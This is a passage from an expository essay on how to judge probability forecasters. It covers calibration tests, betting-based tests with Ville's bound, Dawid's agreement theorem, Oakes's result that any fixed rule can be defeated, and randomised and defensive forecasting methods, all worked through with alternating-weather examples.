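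Dawid and Vovk show how a test can fail this requirement. Two forecasters predict a quantity that turns out to equal 4 every day. The first expects each day's value to be half of the previous day's, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The second expects every value after the first day's to be 2 plus a random error with the same standard deviation, whatever the earlier values were. They make the same forecast for the first day, and because half of 4 is 2, they also make the same forecast on every later day.

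Suppose the judge now asks how surprising the value on day 10 was, given what each forecaster believed at the start. The first forecaster expected values to hover around zero and gave a value of 4 or more a probability of 0.00027. The second gave it 0.023, about 85 times as much. The judge would reject the first forecaster far more firmly than the second, although their records are identical. A test based on the total of all the values would give nearly the same significance level for both in the long run, because it amounts to adding up the errors of the one-step forecasts.

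### Four tests on alternating weather

Over 100 days in the alternating town, the forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since 50 days are wet. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes constant forecasts of one half as "well calibrated but rather poor". The fault appears when the judge selects only the days that follow a wet day. All 50 are dry, although the forecaster gave each a 50% chance of rain. Dawid's 1982 theorem implies that the forecaster must be certain he will pass such tests in the long run, and *On Individual Risk* (2014) concludes that failing any of them discredits his whole distribution.

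That is a statement about the long run, and the judge also needs to know how large a gap is too large after 50 days. The standardised error sum answers this. With x for the outcome (1 or 0) and p for the forecast, it is

$$Z=\frac{\sum (x_i-p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

The numerator is the surplus of wet days over the number the forecasts implied. The denominator is the standard deviation of this surplus if the forecasts were right. Under almost any joint distribution that yields the forecasts, Z is approximately standard normal once the record is long. Over all 100 days, Z is 0. Over the 50 days after a wet day, the surplus is −25 and the standard deviation is 3.54, so Z is −7.1. Over the 49 days after a dry day, which are all wet, Z is +7.0.

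Dawid and Vovk note that a judge may treat the values from non-overlapping selections as independent and add their squares. Here the sum is 99, and a typical sum would be about 2. They also recommend stopping when the total of p(1 − p) reaches a value fixed in advance, rather than after a fixed number of days. A forecaster who says 50% adds 0.25 to that total each day, while one who says 99% adds about 0.01 and so needs about 25 times as many days for the normal approximation to be equally good.

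The third test adds up a proper score, such as the Brier score, over the record. The rival who says 100% and 0% beats the constant forecaster on this test. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) splits the average Brier score into a calibration part, the squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days that received it, and a refinement part, which measures how mixed the weather was on those days. The constant forecaster scores 0 on calibration and 0.25 on refinement. A forecaster who said 75% on odd days and 25% on even days would be miscalibrated and score 0.0625 on calibration. But he would score 0 on refinement, because he never gives a wet day and a dry day the same forecast, so his total would be a quarter of the constant forecaster's.

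The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its total over the record is minus the logarithm of the probability that he gave to the whole history. After ten days the constant forecaster has given the observed weather a probability of 1/1,024, and the rival has given it 1. The ratio of these probabilities is a likelihood ratio. Dawid points out that, viewed this way, it measures relative forecasting success without assuming that either model is true. Dawid and Vovk also let a judge add up the losses from decisions based on the forecasts.

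However, a score can only be judged by comparison. An average Brier score of 0.25 is bad in the alternating town, but it is the best anyone could expect if the weather were a series of fair coin tosses.

In the last test, a gambler bets at the forecaster's own prices. He starts with £1 and may never risk going into debt. Dawid and Vovk call the sequence of his capital a farthingale. It resembles a martingale, but its expected change is zero under each issued forecast, so nobody needs to specify one distribution for the whole sequence.

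Suppose the gambler waits for one day of weather and then, each evening, gives a 90% probability that the weather will keep alternating. The forecaster's price for a ticket that pays £1 if it does is £0.50. With £1 in hand, the gambler buys 1.6 tickets for £0.80 and keeps £0.20. He ends up with £1.80 if the pattern continues and £0.20 if it breaks. The forecaster thinks these outcomes are equally likely, so he expects the gambler to have £1 on average and must regard the bet as fair. If the gambler stakes the same share of his money every evening and the pattern continues, after ten bets he has 1.8¹⁰ pounds, or about £357.

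The multiplier 1.8 is the gambler's probability for what happened, 0.9, divided by the forecaster's, 0.5. Dawid and Vovk note that when the forecasts are probability densities, a gambler can obtain every always-positive farthingale this way, by naming rival probabilities and multiplying his capital by the ratio. Beating a forecaster at his own prices therefore means forecasting better than he does. A gambler who gave 100% to alternation would have doubled his money daily and reached £1,024, but a single break in the pattern would have left him with nothing. The gambler who gave it 90% would still have had about £40 after one break in ten days.

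### Why the tests need no prior

To decide whether 357-fold is a lot, the judge needs to know how often a gambler would do that well against a good forecaster. Dawid and Vovk define a good forecaster by imagining that each evening, after he announces p, a wheel makes the next day wet with probability exactly p. His forecasts are then as good as they could be, whatever his reasons for them.

At the wheel's odds every bet is fair, so the gambler's expected capital remains £1 whatever strategy he uses. Suppose he stops as soon as his capital reaches some amount c, and let a be the probability that he ever gets there. His capital is never negative, so its expected value is at least a × c. That value is at most 1, so a is at most 1/c. The chance of ever reaching £357 against a good forecaster is therefore at most 1 in 357, or 0.28%. Jean Ville published this bound in 1939, and *Sequential Kernel-based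 Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) bases a statistical test on it.

The argument uses only the announced values of p, so the forecaster may follow Bayes' rule, retrain a random forest every night, consult a barometer, choose at random or change his method halfway through. Section 4 of Dawid and Vovk's paper shows that the other three tests also work for any forecasting method, either exactly or for long records. The mathematics is largely that of Dawid's 1982 theorem, which showed that a coherent forecaster must be certain of his own calibration. Here a judge with no opinion about the weather uses the same results to decide when to stop trusting the forecaster. The guarantee is that the test seldom rejects a good forecaster, not that any particular forecaster is good.

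The bound also covers the earlier worry that a judge who tries many checks will find a bad result by luck. If the gambler divides his £1 equally among 60 betting strategies and one of them multiplies its share 357-fold, he ends with about £6, and the 1/c bound applies to that total. He must divide the money beforehand, because choosing the winning bets after seeing ten days of weather shows nothing about the forecasts.

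Dawid and Vovk then remove the wheel, and with it every assumption about how the weather arises. Their game has a forecaster, a statistician who bets, and Nature, who may choose any weather. They prove that the statistician can bet without ever going into debt so that either the forecasts are calibrated or he becomes infinitely rich. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) calls the general result a game-theoretic law of large numbers.

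A simple strategy shows how this is possible. Each evening the gambler buys tickets on rain, and the number he buys is his current capital times a small fraction δ/2. After any number of days n in which the forecasts have been too low by δ or more on average, his capital is at least

$$e^{\,n\delta^{2}/4}.$$

This follows from the inequality ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t², which holds for t between −1/2 and 1/2. He doesn't know δ in advance, or whether the forecasts will be too high or too low, so he splits his £1 among strategies for δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in both directions. If the average error does not tend to zero, at least one of these shares grows without bound. The argument uses only arithmetic and holds for each individual sequence of weather.

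In *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, Shafer (2023) takes the gambler's success as the basic measure of evidence against a forecaster and gives it no deeper justification. He stresses that the forecasts may come from a neural network or a physical weather model instead of a probability distribution. The gambler may also look at the results so far before deciding whether to continue, which an ordinary significance test doesn't allow. If a judge computes Z every evening and stops the first time it passes 1.96, the usual 5% threshold, he will eventually reject even a perfect forecaster, as long as the outcomes remain uncertain. The 1/c bound holds no matter when the gambler stops.

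Researchers who evaluate AI models now use the same method. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets up a betting game for each possible value, from 0 to 1, of the quantity being estimated. A value becomes less credible when the gambler betting against it makes a lot of money. The evaluator may choose each question based on earlier answers, but giving some questions a very small probability of being chosen narrows the range of bets the gambler can safely place.

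### Two good records must agree

In the alternating town, one forecaster failed. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that two forecasters who both pass every test must agree in the long run. This matters because the record would otherwise support both of two forecasters who disagreed.

The theorem concerns computable selection rules, those that a computer program could carry out. Some such limit is necessary because, among all conceivable rules, one always happens to pick out exactly the dry days, and only a perfect forecaster could pass that test. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Vovk says that, for infinite sequences, computability can validly replace the requirement that a strategy be specified in advance. Although there are infinitely many programs, they can be listed one after another, so a coherent forecaster is certain of passing all the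 tests together.

Suppose two computable forecasting rules both pass every computable test on the same sequence of outcomes. If the first rule's forecasts exceeded the second's by at least ten percentage points on infinitely many days, a program could select exactly those days, because it can compute both forecasts the evening before. On the selected days, each rule's average forecast would have to match the frequency of rain. But the two averages would differ by at least ten points, so one of the rules would fail. The same argument works for any other gap, so the difference between the forecasts must shrink to zero.

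In the alternating town, the forecasts of any computable rule that passes all the tests must approach 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. The rival already makes those forecasts and is never wrong.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) studies how two parties can settle disagreements about individual probabilities, and observes that Bayesians who share a prior would not have this problem. In Dawid's theorem, the outcomes bring the forecasters into agreement without a shared prior. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid (2004) contrasts his theorem with a 1962 result by Blackwell and Dubins, under which two forecasters end up agreeing if their distributions give probability zero to the same events. Dawid's theorem does not require this condition, so the two forecasters may hold very different views about every sequence except the one that occurred.

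Dawid suggests treating the agreed values as correct objective probabilities for that sequence, but they depend on the information that the forecasters use. In the town described earlier, 80% of the days after a wet day are wet, and 20% of the days after a dry day are. For someone who never learns the previous day's weather, the agreed value is 50%. For someone who does, it is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. With detailed enough measurements of the atmosphere, the agreed values might all be 0 or 1. Dawid concludes that a person may consistently believe the world is deterministic and still use 50% as the right forecast for what he can observe.

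So the theorem gives the weather program's 70% a possible objective meaning, relative to the data it uses. Dawid showed that no computable procedure can find the agreed values for every sequence, and some sequences have none, because no computable rule is calibrated on them. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proves that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. Yet a coherent computable forecaster gives the set of all such sequences probability zero.

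### What a good record leaves open

The two forecasters with identical records in the alternating town show the weak principle's drawback as well as its appeal. Suppose the pattern breaks on day 101, after 100 days of alternation. One forecaster keeps saying 50%, and the other switches permanently to 90%. The record doesn't help a user choose between them that evening, because neither has ever made a forecast after a break. This is a serious gap for a learning program, which someone may use in new conditions. But the user of a program, unlike the user of a human forecaster, can run it on other towns' histories, including some with breaks, and add the results to the record.

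*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) examines a current version of the problem. Conformal prediction puts error bars on the output of any learner. One common form measures the size of the learner's errors on a set of past cases and chooses an interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. If the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, the interval covers at least 90% of outcomes.

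Suppose a program predicts temperature in a town where 90% of days are calm, with errors spread evenly up to 1 degree either way, and 10% are stormy, with errors spread evenly up to 10 degrees either way. An interval of about ±0.99 degrees covers 90% of all days, but it covers 99% of the calm days and only 10% of the stormy ones. In a second town with the same errors on each kind of day, but where half the days are stormy, the interval covers about 54%. A judge in the first town could have discovered the poor coverage on stormy days by selecting those days, but no selection rule could have revealed it if the town had had no storms.

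The test also requires a long record. Dawid concedes that a definitive test would typically take infinitely many observations, and calls this a potentially serious difficulty. In the 2023 conversation he describes the probability-one standard as "completely unachievable", and adds with a smile that he didn't really mean probability one. Even infinite data can't separate some forecasters. Suppose one always says 50%, while another's forecast exceeds 50% by 40 percentage points divided by the day number, giving 90% on the first day, 70% on the second and 54% on the tenth. The difference shrinks so fast that any event with probability one for one forecaster also has probability one for the other. It follows that no record can refute a single forecast such as 70% for tomorrow.

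The gambler's bound works with finite data and shows how much is needed to detect a given fault. Suppose it rains on 60% of the days for which a forecaster says 50%. A gambler who names 60% multiplies his money by 1.2 on wet days and by 0.8 on dry ones, so he turns £1 into about £7.50 after 100 days and about £23,600 after 500. If the true share is 55%, even a gambler who names 55% has only £1.65 after 100 days and needs about 600 to reach £20. A few months of daily forecasts will expose a forecaster who misses an obvious pattern, but they provide little evidence of an error of five points.

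Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, drops infinite sequences and counts a finite set of forecasts as calibrated when they add up to the number of events that occurred. He then bounds how often a good record would mislead. If the forecasts for a large population of cases are off by 20 percentage points on average, at most about 10% of all possible samples of 200 cases would show an error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500. This is reassuring if the past cases are like a random sample from a population that includes the future ones, which Höltgen acknowledges is an inductive assumption he does not claim to prove.

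Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, makes the related demand that anyone making a claim about future frequencies state what stays fixed from one repetition to the next. Lu also proves that frequencies need not be stable even when forecasts are perfectly correct. For instance, suppose the chance of rain is 80% for 10 days, 20% for the next 100, 80% for the next 1,000 and so on, and a forecaster knows the schedule. His forecasts give the correct chance of rain every day, but the overall share of wet days keeps swinging between roughly 25% and 75%.

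This example also bears on Höltgen's complaint that Dawid's definition of calibration assumes that frequencies settle down. Dawid's 2004 definition requires only that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency shrink to zero, and the forecaster with the schedule meets that requirement. Dawid's approach can assess forecasts even when frequencies are not stable, but it cannot guarantee that a forecaster who has done well so far will continue to do so.

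### Calibration without a joint distribution

A good forecasting record does not guarantee that a learner has coherent beliefs. Any complete forecasting rule determines a joint distribution, but Datta and colleagues prove that an important class of calibrated methods has no joint distribution of the kind those methods assume.

Conformal prediction is closely related to a rule based on ranks. After one temperature reading, the rule assigns equal chances to the next being higher or lower. After four readings, it assigns a 20% chance to each of five intervals: below the lowest reading, between each pair of neighbours, and above the highest. If the readings are exchangeable and never tie, these forecasts are exactly calibrated, because the newest of five readings is equally likely to have any of the five ranks.

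Yet no exchangeable joint distribution in ordinary probability theory produces these forecasts. Two readings are enough to show why. Under the rule, whatever the first reading is, even 1,000 degrees, the second is equally likely to be above or below it. Knowing the first reading therefore doesn't help predict whether it is the higher or the lower of the two, so it has the same distribution in either case. By exchangeability, the same is true of the second reading. The higher reading would then have the same distribution as the lower, which is impossible because one always exceeds the other.

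A user can complete the rank rule by deciding how to spread probability within each gap. The completed rule has a joint distribution, but that distribution is never exchangeable, even though the guarantee of calibration assumes exchangeability. The rank rule therefore cannot reach the highest grade of coherence, and no one could detect this from a record of its forecasts.

The rank rule is coherent under de Finetti's definition, which considers only finite combinations of bets. But Datta and colleagues, building on earlier work by Lane and Sudderth, show that a bettor who combined infinitely many bets could guarantee a win against it. Someone who only wants a reliable interval for tomorrow's temperature can accept this. Conditioning on new information or planning several days ahead requires probabilities that fit together over time, which calibrated intervals don't supply. Datta and colleagues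 recommend carrying a full predictive model from one step to the next and applying the calibrated interval only at the end, as a check on the model's output.

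## Outcomes that defeat any fixed forecasting rule, and randomised forecasts

Suppose a rainmaker controls the weather in a town. Each evening he hears the forecast chance of rain, then makes the next day wet if it is below 50% and dry otherwise.

Laplace's rule forecasts 1/2 for day 1, so the rainmaker keeps it dry. With no wet days out of one, the rule forecasts 1/3, and day 2 is wet. With one wet day out of two, it goes back to 1/2, and day 3 is dry. The next forecasts are 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and 1/2, and the weather keeps alternating. Over all days the forecasts look calibrated, because half the days are wet and the forecasts average nearly 1/2. But every day with a forecast of 1/2 is dry, and every day with a lower forecast is wet.

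Any other fixed rule does as badly. When the forecast is below 50%, the outcome exceeds it by more than 50 percentage points, and otherwise the outcome falls short by at least 50 points. At least one of these two kinds of day keeps recurring, and the average error on those days cannot shrink to zero. Knowing the rainmaker's plan doesn't help the forecaster, because a forecast of 0% brings rain and a forecast of 100% brings a dry day. A gambler who knows the plan can double his money every day. If he has £1 and the forecast is 40%, he buys 1.67 rain tickets for £0.67, and the rain leaves him with £2. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) traces the argument back at least to a 1963 essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

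The weather that defeats one rule may be easy for another forecaster to predict. The weather that defeated Laplace's rule alternated between dry and wet days, so a forecaster who says 0% on odd days and 100% on even days is right every time. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, generalises this with an example he credits to Dawid. If a program computes the forecasts, a second program can run the first, apply the rainmaker's rule to its output and predict the weather perfectly.

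### Oakes's proof

Dawid's 1982 paper had left one escape open. A coherent forecaster would have no conflict with calibration if his joint distribution made him calibrated on every possible sequence, and Dawid thought it "doubtful although not impossible" that such a distribution existed. Oakes closed the escape with a one-page proof. Whenever the forecast is x, let the rainmaker make the next day wet with chance

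$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+\tfrac12 & \text{if } 0\le x\le \tfrac12,\\[2pt] 1-x & \text{if } \tfrac12<x\le 1.\end{cases}$$

On the first line, f(x) is always half a unit above x. On the second line, 1 − x equals x only at x = 1/2, which that line doesn't cover. So f(x) never equals x.

If the forecaster uses a value a on infinitely many days, the weather on those days behaves like independent tosses of a coin that lands "wet" with chance f(a), so the share of wet days tends to f(a), which is not a. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. The forecaster is miscalibrated at every value he keeps using, though sometimes only slightly (it rains on 49% of the days with a 51% forecast). The proof doesn't depend on the forecasts coming from a prior, so it applies equally to a neural network.

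In a comment printed with the paper, Dawid gave a simpler, deterministic version in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. Both versions rely on the probability of rain jumping when the forecast reaches 50%. If the rainmaker instead made that probability a continuous function of the forecast, at least one forecast would be correct, because a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself must map some point to itself.

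### How common are the bad sequences?

Mark Schervish, who also commented on Oakes's paper, showed that every rule fails on uncountably many sequences, too many for even an infinite list. To see why, suppose the rainmaker defeats the forecaster on every day except days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when he can choose rain or no rain. These free days are too rare to correct the averages, so each way of choosing the weather on them gives a different sequence on which the rule fails. Schervish also found uncountably many sequences on which every computable method fails, and concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability." Dawid replied that such sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian assigns probability zero to the whole set.

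Belot tried to rebut this reply with a different measure of size. Two players write an infinite weather record together, taking turns to add as many days as they like. The first player wants the forecaster's errors to average out, both on the days with forecasts below 50% and on the rest. The second player wants to prevent this. On each of her turns, she copies the rainmaker until the average error on one of the two kinds of day reaches 25 points. If the first player starts with 1,000 days of forecasts below 50% whose errors cancel exactly, the second player needs at most 1,000 more days, because each new error is at least 50 points. She can do this on every turn, so the errors never average out on both kinds of day.

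When the second player can always win such a game, topologists call the first player's target set of sequences "meagre" and the sequences outside it typical. Every forecasting rule is therefore miscalibrated on typical sequences. The second player can also use different turns against different computable rules, returning to each rule infinitely often, so a typical sequence makes all computable rules miscalibrated.

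Belot thinks this is embarrassing for anyone who holds that rationality requires coherent probabilities updated by Bayes' rule. By Dawid's theorem, such a person must be certain of being calibrated, while knowing that he would fail to be calibrated on a typical sequence. Belot compares this with the problem of learning the chances behind a device that has infinitely many possible outcomes. Typical priors there fail to find typical true values, and many people conclude that priors that fail so widely deserve suspicion. By that standard, he writes, "every prior is under a cloud". He exempts practical statisticians, for whom calibration in the infinite long run is a remote concern. *Bayesian Orgulity* extends the complaint from calibration to learning the truth in general.

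But "typical" in this sense does not mean probable. When a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability one. In the two-player game, however, the second player can add heads until their share passes 99%, and on her next turn add tails until it drops below 1%. So in a typical sequence the share of heads swings between almost all and almost none forever. By Belot's standard, a person who is sure that a fair coin will land heads about half the time is also overconfident. Belot could answer that the coin's probabilities are an assumption, and a rainmaker need not respect them. He would be right, but the topology is a choice too. The argument then establishes only that failure is always still possible, whatever has happened so far, which Oakes had already shown.

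### Hiding the forecast

Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses each forecast at random can make the long-run gap between his forecasts and the observed frequencies as small as he likes, whatever the weather. The rainmaker must choose the weather without seeing the draw, but may know everything else, including all past forecasts and the probability of each possible forecast tonight. If the rainmaker sees the draw first, he can defeat a forecaster who randomises as easily as one who doesn't.

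Foster and Vohra's later paper *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011) gives a short proof for a fixed number of days and forecasts restricted to multiples of 1/k. Suppose the rainmaker must announce his strategy, which may be a lottery over weather sequences. Each evening the forecaster can work out the chance of rain under that lottery, round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k, and be nearly calibrated. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to every announced lottery, he also has a single lottery of his own that does well whatever the rainmaker does. This proves that a method exists but doesn't supply a usable one. With ten days of weather and forecasts in steps of ten percentage points, the forecaster would need to choose a lottery over 11¹⁰²³ strategies, a number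 with over a thousand digits.

Later methods are far simpler. The one in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) keeps a running gap for each forecast value, which is the number of wet days among the days with that forecast, minus the number the forecast implied. Suppose the forecaster has said 40% on 50 days, of which 24 were wet. The forecast implied 20, so the gap is +4. He has said 50% on 40 days, of which 14 were wet, so that gap is −6. He now picks between these two neighbouring values at random, saying 40% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4, so that the gaps cancel on average (0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6).

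The forecaster tries to keep the sum of the squared gaps small. If he said 40% without randomising and it rained, the gap of 4 would grow to 4.6 and the sum would rise by 5.16. If he said 50% without randomising and the day was dry, the sum would rise by 6.25. When he randomises, the expected rise is only 0.80 if the day is wet and 0.68 if it is dry, because rain widens the gap at 40% but narrows the one at 50%, and the rainmaker doesn't know which forecast will be drawn.

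Such a pair of neighbours is always available unless some value has a gap of exactly zero, in which case the forecaster announces that value. The gap at 0% cannot be negative and the gap at 100% cannot be positive, so if no gap is zero, there must be a positive gap next to a negative one. A constant forecast of 50% through 100 wet days builds up a gap of 50, or 2,500 when squared. With this method, the sum of squared gaps grows by about one a day, plus a term that shrinks as the grid gets finer. *Statistical calibration* (Carvajal, 2009) gives a complete proof for a similar method. It assigns each forecast a range, such as 30% to 40%, and measures the errors of two neighbouring forecasts from the border their ranges share, which makes the expected change exactly zero.

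Bad sequences still exist when the forecaster randomises. Once he has made all his draws, he has in effect followed one fixed rule, and some sequence of weather defeats that rule. The theorem implies only that a sequence chosen without seeing the draws is unlikely to defeat it.

The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) explains that, for the classical methods with m allowed forecast values, the errors over T days total about √(mT), plus T/m from rounding. The total is smallest, at about T^(2/3), when m is about T^(1/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 over a million days, or an average of one percentage point a day. Someone who correctly forecasts 50% for a million tosses of a fair coin would have a total of only about 400, due to chance. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential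 Calibration* (2024) made the first improvement on the 1998 rate, though *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) notes that the proof does not give the size of the improvement. The 2024 paper also proved that a rainmaker can always force a total of order T^0.54389, or about 1,800 over a million days, again ignoring constant factors. So a forecaster who doesn't know the true chances can't quite match one who does, but the difference would be hard to see in any real record.

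### Passing any set of tests

Calibration is only one kind of test. Vovk and Shafer treat every test as a strategy for the gambler who bets at the forecaster's prices. The gambler can divide his money among strategies, so the forecaster needs to defend against only one combined strategy.

Each evening the gambler announces how many rain tickets he would buy at each possible price. If the forecaster knew the true chance of rain, he could announce it, and the gambler would expect to gain nothing. The forecaster doesn't need to know it, because the minimax theorem again shows that he can draw his forecast at random from a distribution that keeps the gambler's expected gain close to zero, whether the day is wet or dry. He lowers the limit on this expected gain each day, so that the total over all days stays below any small amount he chooses. The gambler can then get rich only if the forecaster's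 random draws are unusually favourable to him. If he starts with £1, his chance of ever reaching £100 is at most about 1%.

Ville proved the same bound for a forecaster who announces the true chance of rain every evening. A judge therefore cannot tell the two forecasters apart by seeing that one has passed a betting test of this kind.

The result requires forecasts of ever finer precision. If the forecaster must always use multiples of 10%, randomising no longer protects him from losing money. Suppose the chance of rain is 35% each day, and a gambler buys a rain ticket whenever the price is 30% or less and sells one whenever it is 40% or more. The gambler gains at least £0.05 a ticket on average, however the forecaster chooses his forecasts, and can grow his wealth without limit by staking a small share of it each day. The forecaster can still limit his calibration error. One version of Foster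 and Hart's method keeps the average error to half a grid step, which is five percentage points here, and no method could guarantee less.

The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true chances passes it with probability 95%, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it with probability 95%, whatever the weather does. Foster and Vohra point out in their 2011 survey that keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a forecaster can treat an unknown test as a lottery over known ones.

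### Defensive forecasting

The forecaster needs neither randomness nor secrecy if the tests are continuous, meaning that the number of tickets the gambler buys changes without jumps as the price changes. The forecaster announces a price at which the gambler would neither buy nor sell. If the gambler would buy at every price, the forecaster says 100%, because a ticket that costs £1 cannot make money. If the gambler would sell at every price, the forecaster says 0%. The gambler's capital never grows, even if the rainmaker hears the forecast before he chooses the weather. Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer named this method defensive forecasting.

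To test calibration, the gambler can add up the forecaster's past errors, where each error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. At price p, he gives more weight to days when the forecast was close to p, and buys in proportion to the total. Suppose the weight is one minus the distance between p and that day's forecast, and the rainmaker plays as before, with rain whenever the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster says 50% on day 1, which is dry, so the error is −0.5. The weighted total is then negative at every price, so the forecaster says 0% on day 2, which is wet. After that, he forecasts the price at which the total is zero, which is 50% on day 3 and 25% on day 4. The next three forecasts are 58%, 36% and 54%. Dry and wet days alternate, and the forecasts close in on 50% from both sides.

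This forecaster still badly fails a test that separates forecasts just below 50% from those just above it, since the first are always followed by rain and the second never are. A continuous test has to treat 49.9% and 50.1% almost alike, so it groups those days together, and about half of them were wet. Vovk and Shafer defend the restriction to continuous tests by arguing that no real computation can decide whether a number given to unlimited precision lies below a sharp boundary. The restriction matters little in practice, because few people would act differently on 49.9% and 50.1%. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives the randomised method from the continuous one by smoothing the gambler's moves, so the secret draw replaces the requirement that the test be continuous.

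*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys and recommends these methods, while acknowledging that they have little to do with the future. Its first example is the simplest test, which compares the average forecast with the overall share of wet days. The defensive method for this test is to repeat yesterday's weather, forecasting 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. Whatever the weather, the forecasts then add up to within one of the number of wet days. In Vovk's version, which starts at 50%, the total is never off by more than half a day. By comparison, a forecaster who correctly said 50% for each of 100 coin tosses would typically be off by about five.

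If rainy and dry days alternate, the same forecaster is completely wrong every day after the first, and his Brier score is close to 1, the worst possible. Yet his forecasts are coherent at the highest grade, because their joint distribution is exchangeable. His first forecast is 50%, so the distribution puts half its probability on endless rain and half on endless drought, as the frequency rule's does. A rule can therefore be exchangeable, pass a calibration test on every sequence and still give useless forecasts.

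Perdomo and Recht separate the algorithm, which corrects past errors and comes with a proof, from the assumption that the future will resemble the past. People tend to conflate the two, but the proof doesn't use the assumption, and no statistic of the past data can establish it. Perdomo and Recht advise stating how people will score the forecasts, then deriving forecasts that do well on that score.

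Defensive forecasting can still detect patterns if the tests include them. If the gambler also weights past days by whether the previous day was wet, a defensive forecaster's forecasts in the alternating town must approach 100% after dry days and 0% after wet ones, because any other forecasts would leave a growing error on one of the two kinds of day. Perdomo and Recht show that for tests based on a fixed list of such features, the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and each forecast needs only a short search for the probability at which the total is zero.

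Research in 2026 has mostly worked out what forecasters can achieve with a total error of order √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that this order is also the best possible for calibration with smoothed tests. The best possible order for sharp calibration is still unknown. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) uses defensive forecasting to combine many weak predictors into a strong one. It requires only that errors average out on each feature, not at each forecast value, because a rainmaker can prevent sharp calibration at the √T rate.

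### Knowledge of the weather

A forecaster who guarantees calibration by these methods has learned nothing about tomorrow. Vovk and Shafer suggest calling his numbers "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future", and Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting". So a clean calibration record over all days is weak evidence that the weather program's 70% reflects any knowledge of the weather. Real forecasters often have such records. For example, of 107,962 events that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance, 9% happened. Foster and Hart remark that calibration on yes-or-no events is so easy to achieve that nobody should be surprised to see it, though they don't accuse anyone of hedging.

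How weak the evidence is depends on the tests. Dawid's 1985 theorem implies that if the weather follows a computable law, a forecaster can pass every computable test only if his forecasts agree with that law in the long run. He then forecasts as well as someone who knows the law. An ignorant forecaster can pass more easily when the judge applies few tests or when the weather has no pattern to find. Passing separate tests on days after rain, days with a falling barometer and days in each season is stronger evidence of the weather program's skill than passing one test on all days together.

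Calibration without knowledge also has some practical use. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller in an unfamiliar city deciding whether to unpack an umbrella. If the local forecasts are calibrated, a rule such as "above 70%, take it" works in every city. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) show that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret, meaning that on the days with a given forecast, no other single choice would have served them noticeably better in the long run. This holds for any bounded gains and losses. In the alternating town, however, a constant 50% forecast leads the traveller to make the same choice every day, so he either carries an umbrella on every dry day or gets wet on every rainy one.

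To identify knowledge, then, a judge needs a measure that hedging cannot satisfy. In their paper on calibeating, Foster and Hart propose the whole Brier score, the sum of calibration and refinement. Suppose it rains on 40% of the days for which a forecaster says 70%. His average penalty on those days is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33. Of this, 0.09 is the squared gap between 70% and 40%, which he could remove by saying 40% instead. The other 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6, the variation in the weather among days that he treated as alike. He can reduce that only by separating wetter days from drier ones. If spells of rain usually last exactly two days, a forecaster who notices this can pick out days with a 90% chance of rain, and the variation among them is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

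A forecaster who starts hedging to gain calibration may lose the sorting of days that showed his expertise. Foster and Hart avoid this by replacing each forecast with the share of wet days so far among the days that received the same forecast. In the alternating town, someone who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days scores 0.0625. After the first day of each kind, the replacement forecasts are 100% and 0%, and their average score tends to zero. Whatever the weather, the replacement's long-run score is lower than the original's by the original's whole calibration error. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024) give a similar method for combining several expert forecasters, which guarantees calibration and matches the best expert's score in the long run. They argue that the weather is unlikely to be adversarial, so a method should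 keep whatever the experts know and use the guarantee only as a safeguard.

Refinement has no fixed passing threshold, though, because a judge who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell whether poor refinement comes from the forecaster's ignorance or from the weather. The ranking of two forecasters by refinement can also depend on the scoring rule. *Proper Calibeating* shows that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. But it also gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters in which the first does at least as well as the second on the Brier score and worse on another proper score.

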